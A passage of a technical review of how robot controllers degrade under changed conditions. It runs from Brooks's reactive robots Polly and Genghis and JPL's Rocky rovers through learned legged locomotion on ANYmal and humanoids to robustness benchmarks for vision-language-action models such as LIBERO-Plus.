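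Genghis, the six-legged walker, comes closer to a test of gradual decline because several of its layers deal with the same difficulty. Its basic walking layer uses no sensors. Later layers measure the forces on the legs so that the legs yield on uneven ground, and lift a leg higher when it meets an obstacle. Others use a tilt sensor to switch off the yielding when it would do harm, and whiskers to detect obstacles early. If the whiskers broke, Genghis should still lift a leg after bumping into something. If the force sensors failed too, it should still walk on a flat floor. Brooks reported that Genghis walked successfully over rough terrain, but he didn't report the measurements that would confirm this order of decline, such as the height of obstacle it could cross with each layer switched off.

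Cynthia Ferrell tested a different kind of change on Hannibal, a later six-legged robot from the same laboratory. She disabled sensors and legs, and the controller had to detect the fault and keep walking. It did this by comparing sensors that should agree with each other, which Allen never did. Hannibal's fault tolerance therefore came partly from these added checks, not just from having many parallel parts. Damage is easier to detect than a strange room, because a broken sensor usually disagrees with its neighbours.

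### Polly, a tour guide with written assumptions

The most informative record from this period concerns Polly, a robot that gave tours of the seventh floor of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Ian Horswill, a doctoral student of Brooks's, built it. Polly patrolled the corridors at about one metre per second, offered a tour to anyone who blocked its way, and began the tour if the visitor waved a foot. It had given over a hundred tours by the spring of 1993.

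Horswill's *Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (1994) lists what each of the robot Polly's visual shortcuts assumed about the building, so we can match many of the robot's failures to an assumption that didn't hold. Because he published the assumptions and the failures together, the list is more useful for explaining those failures than as a prediction of them.

The main shortcut measured distance. Fifteen times a second, Polly took a black-and-white image of 64 by 48 pixels with a camera that pointed down at the floor ahead. It marked every pixel where the brightness changed sharply and found the lowest marked pixel in each column. On a flat floor, the base of a distant object appears higher in the image than the base of a near one. If the camera is h metres above the floor and looks down at an angle θ to the base of an object, the distance is

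h / tan θ

Polly did not need exact distances, so it used the height in the image directly.

This method assumes that the floor has no visible texture, so that every edge belongs to an obstacle, and that every obstacle stands on a flat floor. If an object hangs b metres above the floor at a true distance d, the formula overestimates its distance as d × h/(h − b), where h is the camera's height. With the camera 0.6 metres up, a shelf 0.3 metres above the floor and one metre away would seem to be two metres away.

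Polly steered by keeping the distances on its left and right equal and by heading for the point where the corridor's edges converge. A separate process set the speed from the distance straight ahead. For longer trips, a navigator process compared the current view with 32 stored views of landmarks and used the landmarks' rough coordinates to choose where to turn. Polly used this small stored model to find its way but avoided obstacles reactively.

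Horswill took Polly to other floors of the building and to the computer science department at Brown University without changing any settings. These trips and the long runs on its home floor produced the following failures:

| Assumption | Where it broke down | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The floor has no visible edges | Shiny tiles that reflected the ceiling lights | Polly braked for reflections and could back away from them into a wall |
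| The floor has no visible edges | Boundaries between carpets, parallel to the walls | It stayed in the strip between the boundary and the wall |
| The floor has no visible edges | Shafts of sunlight from office doors | It stopped and searched for a way round, and once grazed a doorway |
| Obstacles show up as edges | Dim corridors at Brown | It sometimes drove into walls |
| A landmark looks the same on every visit | Water bottles moved in the kitchen doorway | It no longer recognised the kitchen when heading west |
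| A landmark looks the same on every visit | A visitor standing in the way | It missed the landmark |
| There is room to turn in stages | Narrow dead ends at Brown | It backed into walls |

Most of Polly's errors in obstacle detection were false alarms. It treated anything that differed from plain carpet as an obstacle, so it stopped for sunlight or a reflection when the way was clear. These stops slowed the robot down but did little harm. Allen's sonar made the opposite error with polished walls, which it registered as free space.

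The collisions at Brown are more serious. Neither assumption behind the distance shortcut concerns light, but an edge detector also needs enough contrast between the wall and the carpet. Horswill argued that running several strategies in parallel makes a robot robust when they fail independently. For example, when the point of convergence was wrong, balancing the distances compensated for it and the speed control prevented a collision. In a dark corridor, however, poor light impaired Polly's steering methods and braking together, because they all depended on edges in the same image. Horswill noted that nearly any vision system would have had trouble there, so a world model built from the same images might not have helped.

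One failure on the home floor shows how hard it can be to repair such a shortcut. Polly treated very dark areas as obstacles because edge detection is unreliable there. When somebody replaced the ceiling lights with dimmer ones, a shadow appeared on the right side of a corridor. Polly veered left to avoid it, so gradually that it still registered the corridor as straight. It then lost sight of the right-hand wall, mistook the missing wall for a landmark, and turned. Lowering the darkness threshold fixed this error, but Polly then no longer stopped for dark obstacles in dark places. During the test, Horswill worked around the problem by putting an obstacle opposite the shadow so that Polly could not veer.

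Ian Horswill handled some carpet boundaries by adding a test that made his robot Polly ignore horizontal edges when it approached a boundary directly. The test could not help with boundaries that ran along the corridor. Each patch like this lets the robot handle one more case, but doesn't make it better at handling surprises in general.

### What Polly kept when a part failed

Brooks's argument predicts that a failure in one layer should leave the others working. Polly provides some direct evidence. It had no landmarks on the other floors, so Horswill switched the navigator off there. The lower layers, which needed no map, still followed corridors and avoided obstacles on every floor he tried except the ninth and the basement, which had the shiny tiles.

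The same separation appeared in four tours that Horswill videotaped on the night he finished the system for picking up visitors. On one tour, a visitor blocked Polly's view and it missed the landmark at the lifts, so it failed to veer and ended up facing a wall. After two seconds, a process that turns the robot when it is stuck sent it into the right corridor, where it recognised the kitchen and completed the tour. On another, Polly mistook an office for the playroom, turned too early and drove into an alcove with a printer. Horswill ended that tour and let the robot drive with the navigator off until it recognised its position again. The other two tours went well, so three of the four succeeded.

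At the printer alcove, a higher layer kept sending bad commands. The lower layers still prevented collisions but could not detect that the turn was wrong. In the worst case, Polly's recorded position was east of its goal while it stood at the western end of the building. The navigator and the process for freeing a stuck robot then kept reversing each other's turns. Horswill recommended giving the robot a way to detect that it was lost, but he had not built this in.

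Polly's landmark recognition also supports Kirsh's warning that easily detected cues may not be stable. The robot could recognise a place either from a stored image of 16 by 12 pixels or from a few features, such as an opening on the left. Horswill (1993) reports in *Polly* that the robot recognised the kitchen from images on eight of ten westward trips and all ten eastward trips. But if a chair was in view when he took the image, the match failed unless the chair stayed in exactly the same place. He therefore used features for every landmark except the kitchen, because the layout of corridors changes less often than the position of chairs.

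Horswill also ran Polly in five long tests, most lasting 45 minutes and one lasting 90. Three went perfectly until somebody stopped the robot. In the last test, it completed about 30 laps and made three errors, one caused by the shadow and two by shafts of sunlight, which he dealt with by closing office doors. In another test, he accidentally gave Polly a wrong heading after a fault in its base, and it still drove most of a lap. He then triggered a command to go home, which competed with the patrol process for control of the navigator over several laps. Each process worked as designed, but nothing prevented them from running at the same time.

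These results are limited because Horswill tested his own robot and sometimes changed the building when it no longer fitted the robot's assumptions. He compared Polly's speed with that of other robots but did not run a robot with a world model in the same corridors. He called much of his data anecdotal, and he doubted that a figure such as "fails 2% of the time" could mean much for a complicated robot in a complicated place. The failures he catalogued are still useful because they show which features of a building to vary in a proper test.

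His records also suggest which of Polly's weaknesses came from its reactive design. The robot had no memory of obstacles, so it could not brake for an object that had left its view. A short-lived map of its immediate surroundings would have helped. But updating its commands 15 times a second was an advantage. At one metre per second, Polly moved less than seven centimetres between images, so a mistake in one image did not commit it to a long path. A robot that took ten seconds over each decision would have to find ten metres of safe path in advance to travel at the same speed.

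### Counted trials with a Mars rover

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tried reactive control because radio signals take too long to reach Mars for a person on Earth to steer a rover directly, and because small rovers have too little power for large computers (Ivlev, Gat and colleagues, 1994). *Reactive Navigation Through Rough Terrain* (Miller, Desai and colleagues, 1992) describes experiments with Rocky III, a small rover that crossed rough ground outdoors, searched a chosen area for soft soil, took a sample and delivered it to a container at its base. The rover's program needed only about ten kilobytes of memory.

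Matthies and colleagues then tested a rebuilt version, Rocky 3.2, to see how the rover for the 1996 Mars Pathfinder mission might perform. They used a 4 by 12 metre indoor arena of sand and rocks, where ceiling cameras tracked the robot's true position to within a few centimetres. With no hazard in view, the rover drove forward and turned towards its goal. If it detected a hazard on one side, it turned on the spot towards the other side until the way was clear. For a hazard in the centre, it turned right if that side was clear and left otherwise. It kept no map and did not remember earlier hazards.

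The researchers placed rocks 25 to 35 centimetres across at random and gave the rover a goal 7.6 metres away. They measured difficulty by the number of rocks per square metre:

| Rocks per square metre | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Runs counted as successful | 12 | 6 | 4 |

At the highest density, the rover once got stuck between two rocks until its batteries ran out. Another run ended when the rover clearly could not find a way through. Both failures are plausible for a robot without memory, since it may turn away from one rock towards another it has already met.

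The table is one of the few early degradation curves for a reactive robot, but it has too little data to show the curve's shape. If the two failures had been equally likely in any of the 24 runs, both would have fallen in the densest setting about 5% of the time, so the decline is probably real. Six successes out of six are also compatible with a true success rate only slightly above 60%, so the rover's performance could have fallen gradually from the easiest setting onward or dropped suddenly between the last two. The researchers estimated that the landing site might have between 0.65 and 2.0 obstacles per square metre, and most of that range was above the densities they had tested.

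They also ran 40 trials with rocks of mixed sizes covering 6% of the ground, the most common value on Mars. They counted 39 trials as successful, and in the other the rover failed to find a path. But rocks were likely to cover nearly 20% of the landing site, so these trials were run on considerably easier ground than the mission expected.

The arena was also too narrow for the rover to make long detours. In a longer version of the study, under the same title, Matthies, Gat and colleagues describe how they laid out the rocks symmetrically about a line near each edge. When the rover reached the line, they turned it to the mirror-image heading, as if it had continued into a reflected copy of the arena. This gave the rover more room, but it met the same rocks in reverse.

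A more important weakness is that a run counted as successful when the rover's estimated position was at the goal. The rover calculated its position from wheel turns and a sensor that measured its rotation rate, and both drifted. After the 40 runs on mixed rocks, the typical error in position was 0.69 metres and the worst was 2.45 metres. One run counted as successful ended 1.4 metres from the goal. The rover was 65 centimetres long and would have to place an instrument against a particular rock, so some of these runs would have failed on Mars.

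The rover's position estimate degraded before its steering did. On mixed rocks, the typical heading error was 8 degrees and the worst was 37. The published error rate for level sand without rocks implies a typical error of about 2.4 degrees over the same distance. Scraping against rocks shook the rotation sensor, and in one run the rover failed to detect a rock and scraped along it. The steering rule still avoided most hazards, but it steered the rover towards the wrong place, and the rover had no way to detect this. Polly had likewise kept avoiding obstacles after losing track of where to go.

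Even a change of speed could increase position error. The flight rover would drive about 22 times more slowly than Rocky 3.2, so a sensor that drifts with time would build up more error over each metre. Scaling up the measured drift gave an expected sideways error of about 1.25 metres after a ten-metre drive. The longer version of the study treats this scaling as an upper limit. The planned remedies included a sun sensor for measuring direction, regular position updates from outside the rover, and tests of steering with a map at higher rock densities.

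### Why builders added planners

By the late 1990s, many builders had compromised by keeping reactive control at the bottom and putting other kinds of program above it. In *COLBERT*, Konolige noted some convergence on a common architecture for mobile robots. The magazine article *Robot Control and Colbert* describes the lower parts of this architecture. A controller carries out behaviours such as following a corridor or avoiding obstacles. A sequencer above it starts and monitors these behaviours, and decides when one has finished its job or no longer contributes to the task.

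James Firby developed an influential sequencer in the late 1980s. His reactive action packages gave the robot several methods for each subtask, so that it could try another when one failed. Gat's ATLANTIS system added a planner as a third layer. In his 1998 account, Gat distinguished the layers by their use of memory. The controller stores little or nothing, the sequencer records what has happened, and the planner predicts what might happen. The slow planner runs alongside the controller, so the robot can still dodge a person while the planner works out a route.

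Longer and more varied tasks were a major reason for adding planners to reactive robots. Horswill showed that Polly could manage without a route planner because the corridors on its floor formed a grid, so it only had to turn towards the goal at each crossing. In a building with a more complicated layout, that rule could lead into a dead end, and a planner would have to choose the corridors. The reactive layer could still drive the robot along them in the same way. The planner would let the robot reach more places but would not improve its ability to avoid obstacles such as chairs.

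Another reason was that subsumption programs were hard to extend. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone experimented with the architecture in 1991 and found that higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers could not design the layers independently. According to Gat, even a small change to a lower layer or to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller. *A Multitasking Behavioral Control System* (Klarer, 1994) describes the software of a lunar rover at Sandia National Laboratories, which Klarer designed partly to ease problems that others had met with subsumption, especially when using several processors and strict timing. These difficulties affect the engineer more than the finished robot, but they undermine the idea that builders can add layers without changing what already works.

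Sequencers were also added for robustness, mainly to recover from failed steps. Polly gave its tours from fixed scripts and could not make a new plan when a step failed. A sequencer that checks the result of each step can repeat a failed step or choose another method. This addresses the silent failures in which a robot keeps moving in the wrong direction, if the check doesn't rely on the faulty sensor that caused the failure.

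Reactive control also made some robots harder to predict. JPL tried both planning and reactive control, and *Autonomous rough terrain navigation* contrasts planning methods, which needed a lot of computing and memory, with reactive ones, which needed less but whose behaviour was harder to model. For a mission that no repair crew can reach, an engineer may prefer a more predictable robot, even if it isn't more reliable on average.

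The spread of hybrid designs is weak evidence against Brooks's claim about graceful degradation, because builders adopted them to make robots do more and to make programs easier to maintain. They also kept the reactive layer to avoid nearby obstacles while the higher layers were slow or wrong, which was the job Allen, Polly and the rovers had done best.

### Robot vacuum cleaners

Robot vacuum cleaners brought reactive control from the laboratory into millions of homes. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, launched the Roomba in 2002. Early models had no map of the home. They moved in spirals, followed walls, and changed direction after bumping into something. Later cleaners from several companies used lasers or cameras to build maps, and iRobot introduced its first mapping model, the Roomba 980, in 2015.

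A simple calculation shows what a map is worth for this task. Suppose a cleaner without a map visits patches of floor at random. Once it has travelled far enough to have covered the whole floor c times over, the expected share of the floor that it has cleaned at least once is

1 − e^(−c)

A cleaner moving completely at random would cover about 63% of the floor after sweeping an area equal to the floor's, 86% after sweeping twice that area, and 95% after three times. A cleaner that maps where it has been can drive in parallel rows and cover nearly all the accessible floor in little more than one pass. Real cleaners don't move completely at random, and furniture makes some areas harder to reach, but the calculation shows why wandering uses so much time and battery. A map also lets the robot return to its charger, resume where it stopped, and clean a single room on request.

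These advantages all concern efficiency and the range of tasks, but wandering has an advantage in robustness. A wandering cleaner doesn't depend on knowing its position, so it works the same way after somebody has moved the sofa. A cleaner that navigates by camera may lose its position in a dark room and miss part of the floor. Manufacturers therefore had good reason to keep bumpers and drop sensors on mapping cleaners. These connect directly to the motor controls and can stop a cleaner at the top of the stairs even when its map is wrong.

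## Field trials of walking robots outdoors

Walking robots can show how much of a single job a robot can still do without its map. A vacuum cleaner can't show this because it uses its map and its bumpers for different jobs. The same four-legged machine can find its footing by touch and joint sensing, or it can map the ground ahead with cameras or lasers. Engineers call the first kind of sensing proprioception, or body sensing. It includes joint angles, joint speeds, and the tilt and rotation of the body. The six-legged Genghis also relied mainly on body sensing, but the robots described here run learned neural networks instead of Genghis's layers of control.

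### Walking by body sensing alone

In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues published a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that used no cameras or lasers. They trained it in simulation in two stages. A teacher network learned to walk by trial and error, using information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact shape of the ground and the friction under each foot. A student network then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only the robot's body sensors. A single set of joint readings rarely shows whether the ground is soft or steep, so the student received a series of recent readings. As the robot improved, the training program made the terrain more difficult but kept it passable.

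The robot then walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and gushing water, none of which had been in the simulator. No earlier published controller had enabled a legged robot to cross such ground.

Camera images of a snowy forest look nothing like a simulator, but what a leg senses there differs much less. In snow, a foot lands later than expected and may slip, and a robot trained on randomly shaped ground has already made many early, late and unsteady landings. This is probably why training on simple terrain carried over so well. The result fits Brooks's argument that a controller is immune to changes in whatever its projection leaves out, although the varied training may have contributed as much as the narrow projection.

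The drawback is that the robot has to touch an obstacle before it can react. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, measured this drawback by comparing the 2020 controller with a new one that also uses a map of the ground. They had ANYmal attempt wooden steps between 12 and 36.5 centimetres high, ten times per height. Without the map, its success rate dropped at 20 centimetres, when its front legs began to catch on the step. With the map, it lifted its legs in advance and climbed reliably up to 30.5 centimetres. It hesitated in front of steps above 32 centimetres, which had been at or beyond its physical limits in training. On an obstacle course, the robot with the map needed no help, but the experimenters had to lift and push the one without it.

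The new controller was also twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres per second compared with 0.6. A map can help even there, because a robot that can't detect the next obstacle has to walk as if there might be one at every step. In simulations of a two-legged robot, *No More Blind Spots* (2025) found that a policy without vision produced high, exaggerated steps that used a lot of energy. But the two ANYmal controllers were also trained differently, so the map may not explain the whole difference in speed.

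### How the map goes wrong

ANYmal maps the height of the ground around it and updates the map 20 times a second. The controller reads 52 heights around each foot, up to 48 centimetres away. To place new measurements correctly, the robot has to estimate how far it has moved. It does this partly from its leg movements, on the assumption that a foot on the ground doesn't slip.

Miki and colleagues recorded several ways in which outdoor conditions corrupt the map:

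| Surroundings | What goes wrong | Result in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective metal floor | Light bounces off, so some depth readings are badly wrong | A trench |
| Snow, with stereo cameras | The cameras find no texture to match | No data |
| Deep snow or soft vegetation | The sensors measure the top surface | Ground higher than where the feet come to rest |
| Overhanging branches | The map can store only one height per spot | A tall obstacle |
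| Slippery or soft ground | The estimate of the robot's position drifts | Heights in the wrong places |
| Steep climbs | Structures hide the ground behind them | Gaps |

Earlier controllers that assumed an accurate map were unreliable outdoors. According to Miki and colleagues, builders usually left out visual information there or added hand-written reflexes.

### A learned gate

Miki and colleagues trained their controller to use the map only as far as it was reliable. A student controller learned to copy a teacher controller's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain from heights that the simulator had corrupted. The corruption was mild in 60% of cases. In 30%, the simulator shifted the heights under each foot, as if the robot's position had drifted or the ground were soft. In the remaining 10%, it added so much noise that the map was useless.

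Fifty times a second, a network with a memory combines the body readings, the map features l, and what it has stored from earlier steps into a provisional estimate b′. From b′, it computes a gate α, which consists of 96 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each map feature. The final estimate is

b = g(b′) + α × l

where g is another small network and the multiplication is done feature by feature. A value of α near 1 lets a map feature through, and a value near 0 blocks it. The gate can't shut the map out completely, because the map features also go into b′, where the network has to learn to discount them in some other way.

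The researchers tested this with a block of foam that looks solid but can't support a foot, much like deep snow or a bush:

1. The sensors measure the top of the foam, so the map contains a step.
2. The controller follows the map and raises a foot to stand on the step.
3. The foot sinks, and the body readings no longer fit a solid step.
4. The network lowers its estimate of the terrain height, and the robot adjusts its gait.
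5. The lower estimate stays in the network's memory after the foot has left the foam.

A transparent acrylic block caused the opposite error. The sensors missed it, so the robot walked as if on flat ground until it hit the block, and then the network raised its estimate of the ground height. On a slippery platform, the robot's feet slid, which made its position estimate and therefore its map inaccurate. The controller relied on body sensing until the map stabilized.

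In the most drastic test, the researchers covered the sensors completely and sent ANYmal up and down two stairs. The controller received random numbers instead of heights. The robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. Miki and colleagues reported no success rates for these tests, but the tests do show the kind of partial loss of ability within a single run that Brooks asked for. The robot could no longer prepare for a stair, but it could still walk.

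Subsumption cannot block bad commands that a higher layer keeps sending. A learned gate can block a map that keeps arriving but is wrong, because the legs provide separate information about the ground, whereas the robot Allen had only sonar.

### Practice at walking without the map

This robustness to bad maps came largely from parts of the design and training other than the gate, which mainly helped the robot use a good map. In simulation, Miki and colleagues trained a student without a gate and compared how far its actions and those of the student with the gate deviated from the teacher's. The student with the gate was closer to the teacher on all ten types of terrain when the map was accurate, but the two were about equally close when the map was very noisy.

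A newer experiment separates these factors more clearly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, that walks with a depth camera. Its teacher used a terrain map, which the training program hid at random so that the teacher also learned to walk without it. The student's gate is either open or closed. It closes when a reliability score falls below 0.5, and reopens only at 0.8, so that it doesn't flicker. They ran three versions in simulation with severely corrupted depth images, 100 times on each terrain. The success rates, in per cent, were:

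| Version | Rough flat ground | Uphill | Downhill | Up stairs | Down stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher never practised without the map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher practised without it, student has no gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| Teacher practised without it, student has a gate | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Controllers that had practiced without the map succeeded in at least 73% of runs, while those that had not failed completely. The gate and the uncertainty estimate that feeds it added 4 to 22 percentage points to the success rate. A fallback therefore has to be trained, and a second source of information is not enough to provide one.

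The corruptions in the table were stronger versions of three types that the student had met in training, so they only partly test unfamiliar conditions. The gate also rejected two new types, stripes and oval patches that resembled reflections. Wang and colleagues left gaps and high platforms out of the comparison because a robot needs to sense them before reaching them.

### From an Alpine hike to humanoids

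The best-known outdoor trial of Miki and colleagues' controller was a hike on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. The route was 2.2 kilometres long, climbed 120 metres, and had slopes of up to 38%, with wet rock on the way up and slippery tree roots on the way down. ANYmal reached the summit in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the time on the official hiking sign. It finished the whole route in 78 minutes, compared with a hiking planner's estimate of 76. Vegetation above the robot sometimes caused severe errors in its map, but the robot never fell. It stopped only for the team to reattach a shoe and change batteries. The same controller drove four ANYmals over more than 1,700 metres of tunnels, urban structures and caves in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, also without a fall.

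Two-legged robots can now walk similar distances. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid walked 1.3 kilometres through an industrial heritage park in 40 minutes, over stairs, high platforms, rough ground and grassy slopes, without a misstep or a reset. It averaged 0.54 metres per second, slightly faster than ANYmal's 0.47 on the mountain.

Humanoids can also handle some terrain that they can't see. *STEP* (2026) reports 98 successes in 100 indoor trials on a real robot. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials where it climbed 15-centimetre stairs backwards and came down again with no view of the stairs behind it. Both failures happened at a 70-centimetre gap. The study tested only one controller, so it can't show which part of the design was responsible for these results.

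### Adding a learned world model

ANYmal's map describes the ground but does not predict how the robot's view will change. *CAP* (2026) gives the Unitree G1 humanoid a learned world model that also predicts these changes. The model reconstructs a clean depth image from a corrupted one, and predicts ahead when the images contain no useful information. The controller always combines these predictions with the output of a second network, which uses only body sensing and runs five times as often. The controller does not use the predictions to plan.

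*CAP* compares this controller in simulation with three others. PIE uses depth images and learns to reconstruct terrain heights. The policy from *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) feeds depth images directly into the controller, because maps depend on precise knowledge of the robot's position. The last one switches completely between a policy with vision and one without. The average success rates over stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles were:

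| Controller | Clean images | Heavily corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| PIE | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Hiking in the Wild | 91.3% | 47.6% |
| Switch | 93.6% | 20.1% |

With corrupted images, the switching controller succeeded on stairs in 80.6% of runs but failed every time on the other obstacles. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the switching controller had trained only with ordinary sensor noise, while the others had trained with heavy corruption. Without that training, CAP's success rate fell from 97.9% to 89.2%, about the same as PIE's. No version tested removes only the world model, so we can't tell how much of CAP's advantage comes from it.

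The researchers then covered the camera of a real G1, with five trials for each combination:

| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Partly covered | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Fully covered | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

Partial loss of vision hardly mattered, but with complete loss the robot could only climb stairs. A robot can feel a stair with its foot and try again, but it can't feel a gap until its foot is already in it. This also explains why shutting out vision worked so well in *PROOF*, which tested it only on ground that a robot can cross by touch, and so badly in CAP's comparison, which included obstacles that a robot can't cross that way. Whether a robot can safely drop its model of the surroundings depends on the terrain at least as much as on the controller. Miki and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger at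 cliff edges, where the map is incomplete and their controller treats the missing part as more ground, so the robot may step off.

When the images are useless, the world model predicts from the terrain in its training data, and on unfamiliar ground this prediction can drift away from the real terrain. *CAP* calls this "overshoot". To keep the controller from relying too heavily on the model, *CAP* sometimes deleted the model's output during training, added noise to it, or replaced it with the output from another simulated robot. *CAP* also reports outdoor runs of the G1 on grass, stairs and a platform, but gives no success rates for them.

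### Failures sorted by cause

Some failures have little to do with whether a robot relies on a map or body sensing. In *RPL* (2026), a humanoid completed 6 of 10 runs over a whole obstacle course. It failed when a foot landed too close to the edge of a stepping stone or staircase, or when a swinging load upset the robot's balance. Its feet are 21 centimetres long and the stones were 25 centimetres across, so even a centred foot had only two centimetres to spare at each end.

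Other failures come from errors in the map, even when the sensors work perfectly. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) tested a standard mapping program in simulation with noiseless sensors and an exact position. The robot failed to climb onto a box because the map had gaps where its view was blocked, and its training had not included such gaps. On a high platform, a learned mapping network predicted solid floor under the robot's feet where there was none, and the robot misstepped and could not recover. This second error is more dangerous because the controller cannot distinguish the false floor from a real one, whereas it can learn to move cautiously around gaps in the map.

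Even an accurate map can omit what matters. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (2026) tested a humanoid that relied only on a map of heights, with five runs on each of three types of floor. The robot's contact rate was at most 20% for obstacles that were clear in the map, between 20% and 80% for ambiguous ones, and 100% on all three floors for hazards that the map could not show. Such a map is a narrow projection in Brooks's sense, and it gives no sign of failure when a hazard is level with the floor. Walking by touch would not solve this, because the robot would detect such a hazard only by stepping on it.

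### Limits of outdoor trials

The Etzel hike alone doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of falls, though the other trials make one less likely. If falls happen at random, a robot that averages 1.4 falls per kilometre still has about a 5% chance of walking the hike's 2.2 kilometres without falling, as this one did. The trials may also understate the risk of falling, because researchers choose the routes and have good reason to avoid places where they expect an expensive robot to break.

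Outdoor trials rarely measure the size of the distribution shift either. Nobody on the Etzel varied the depth of the mud or the density of the branches, so the hike provides at most one point on a degradation curve. The best approximations to full curves come from indoor tests and simulations. *CAP*, for instance, lowered the image quality in eight stages and found a gradual decline for its own controller and an abrupt drop for the switching one. Outdoor trials also test only part of a robot's job. ANYmal's controller receives a desired speed and direction as input, so its success doesn't show how well the robot would choose a route in unfamiliar terrain.

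Memory makes it even harder to tell what these trials imply for reactive control. When ANYmal stops using its map, it still estimates the terrain from its recent steps, as the foam test showed. Its network was trained to reconstruct the terrain, so this estimate is closer to an explicit model than the implicit world models in the theorems are. *SleepWalking* (2026) describes similar designs for robots without cameras, in which an estimator infers the terrain and the robot's speed from past body readings. It warns that errors in this estimate can spread to the controller, the same weakness Doyle found in LQG.

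The trials mostly compare robots that have a map and a short memory with robots that have only the memory. Miki and colleagues also trained student controllers without a recurrent memory in simulation, giving them only the last few joint readings. These controllers failed to reconstruct the hidden information about the terrain and performed worse than the ones with a memory.

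## Benchmark tests of learned policies under changed conditions

ANYmal's controllers learned in simulation, where the robot stumbled and recovered many times. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn mainly from recordings of people steering robots through tasks, and these recordings contain few mistakes. VLAs therefore have few examples of recovery to learn from, even for the conditions they were trained in.

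### Learning from demonstrations

Each recording pairs the camera images at each moment with the action the person chose next, and training adjusts the network until its actions match the person's. OpenVLA, an open model released in 2024, learned from about 970,000 such recordings. It divides each component of an action into 256 steps and predicts the right step much as a language model predicts the next word. Engineers then usually train the model further on a smaller set of recordings of the task they want done.

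The recordings cover only the situations that the person got into. If the robot moves its hand a centimetre too far to the left, the next image differs slightly from any in the recordings, so the next action is more likely to be wrong and may move the hand even further off. The policy creates its own distribution shift by drifting away from familiar states, even if nothing else in the room has changed.

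Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, this limit is 1. If the robot recovered immediately after every mistake, the extra cost would be at most about Tε, or 0.01.

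The square comes from the worst case. Since ε is an average over all steps, every mistake could fall on the first step. The policy would then go wrong in 1% of runs, never return to a familiar state, and receive the full penalty for all 100 steps, for an average penalty of 1 per run. If the mistakes were spread evenly, the limit would be about half as high. Real policies can do much better, because a slightly misplaced hand often still produces an image that the network can use.

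Engineers can also teach recovery directly. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a training method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections. Its developers tested it on laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and it roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of these tasks.

### Acting in blocks

Most VLAs for robot arms output a block of actions at a time, partly to limit drift. A policy that decides once every ten steps makes 10 decisions in a 100-step task, but each wrong decision can affect ten steps. By the same reasoning as before, the limit becomes 10 × 10² × ε, or 1,000ε instead of 10,000ε. This lowers the limit only if the policy is less than ten times as likely to get a whole block wrong as a single action.

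Executing actions in blocks weakens feedback. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, using blocks of ten actions from recordings made at 20 actions per second. A robot that finishes such a block before using a new image acts without visual feedback for half a second. If somebody nudges the cup just after the last image, the hand continues towards the old position. Polly, by comparison, updated its commands 15 times a second. Some systems avoid pauses by computing the next block while the current one is running, but the robot must still follow the current block until the next is ready.

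### How LIBERO-Plus changes a task

Many VLAs succeed in more than 95% of runs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested how much of this success survives when the scene changes. They started from LIBERO's 40 tasks, which form four groups, and had a program generate 500 variants for each group and each of seven kinds of change. From these 14,000 candidates they removed the variants that all or nearly all of their models solved, and then balanced the rest. This left 10,030 tasks:

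| Kind of change | What the program alters | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and direction of the outside camera | 1,599 |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 1,550 |
| Instruction | Wording, irrelevant detail, descriptions in place of names | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the walls, floor and table | 1,076 |
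| Sensor noise | Four types of blur, and fog | 1,601 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a target that starts in a different place | 1,525 |

The goal of each task stays the same, so these are distribution shifts. Some are large, though Fei and colleagues describe them as modest. For example, the camera can end up twice as far from the scene. Each score below is an average over slight and drastic changes of one kind.

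### Which changes do most harm

The table gives success rates in per cent. The bottom two rows come from *Faster-WAM* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which takes them from other papers.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Layout | Instruction | Light | Background | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.2 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
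| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 55.8 |
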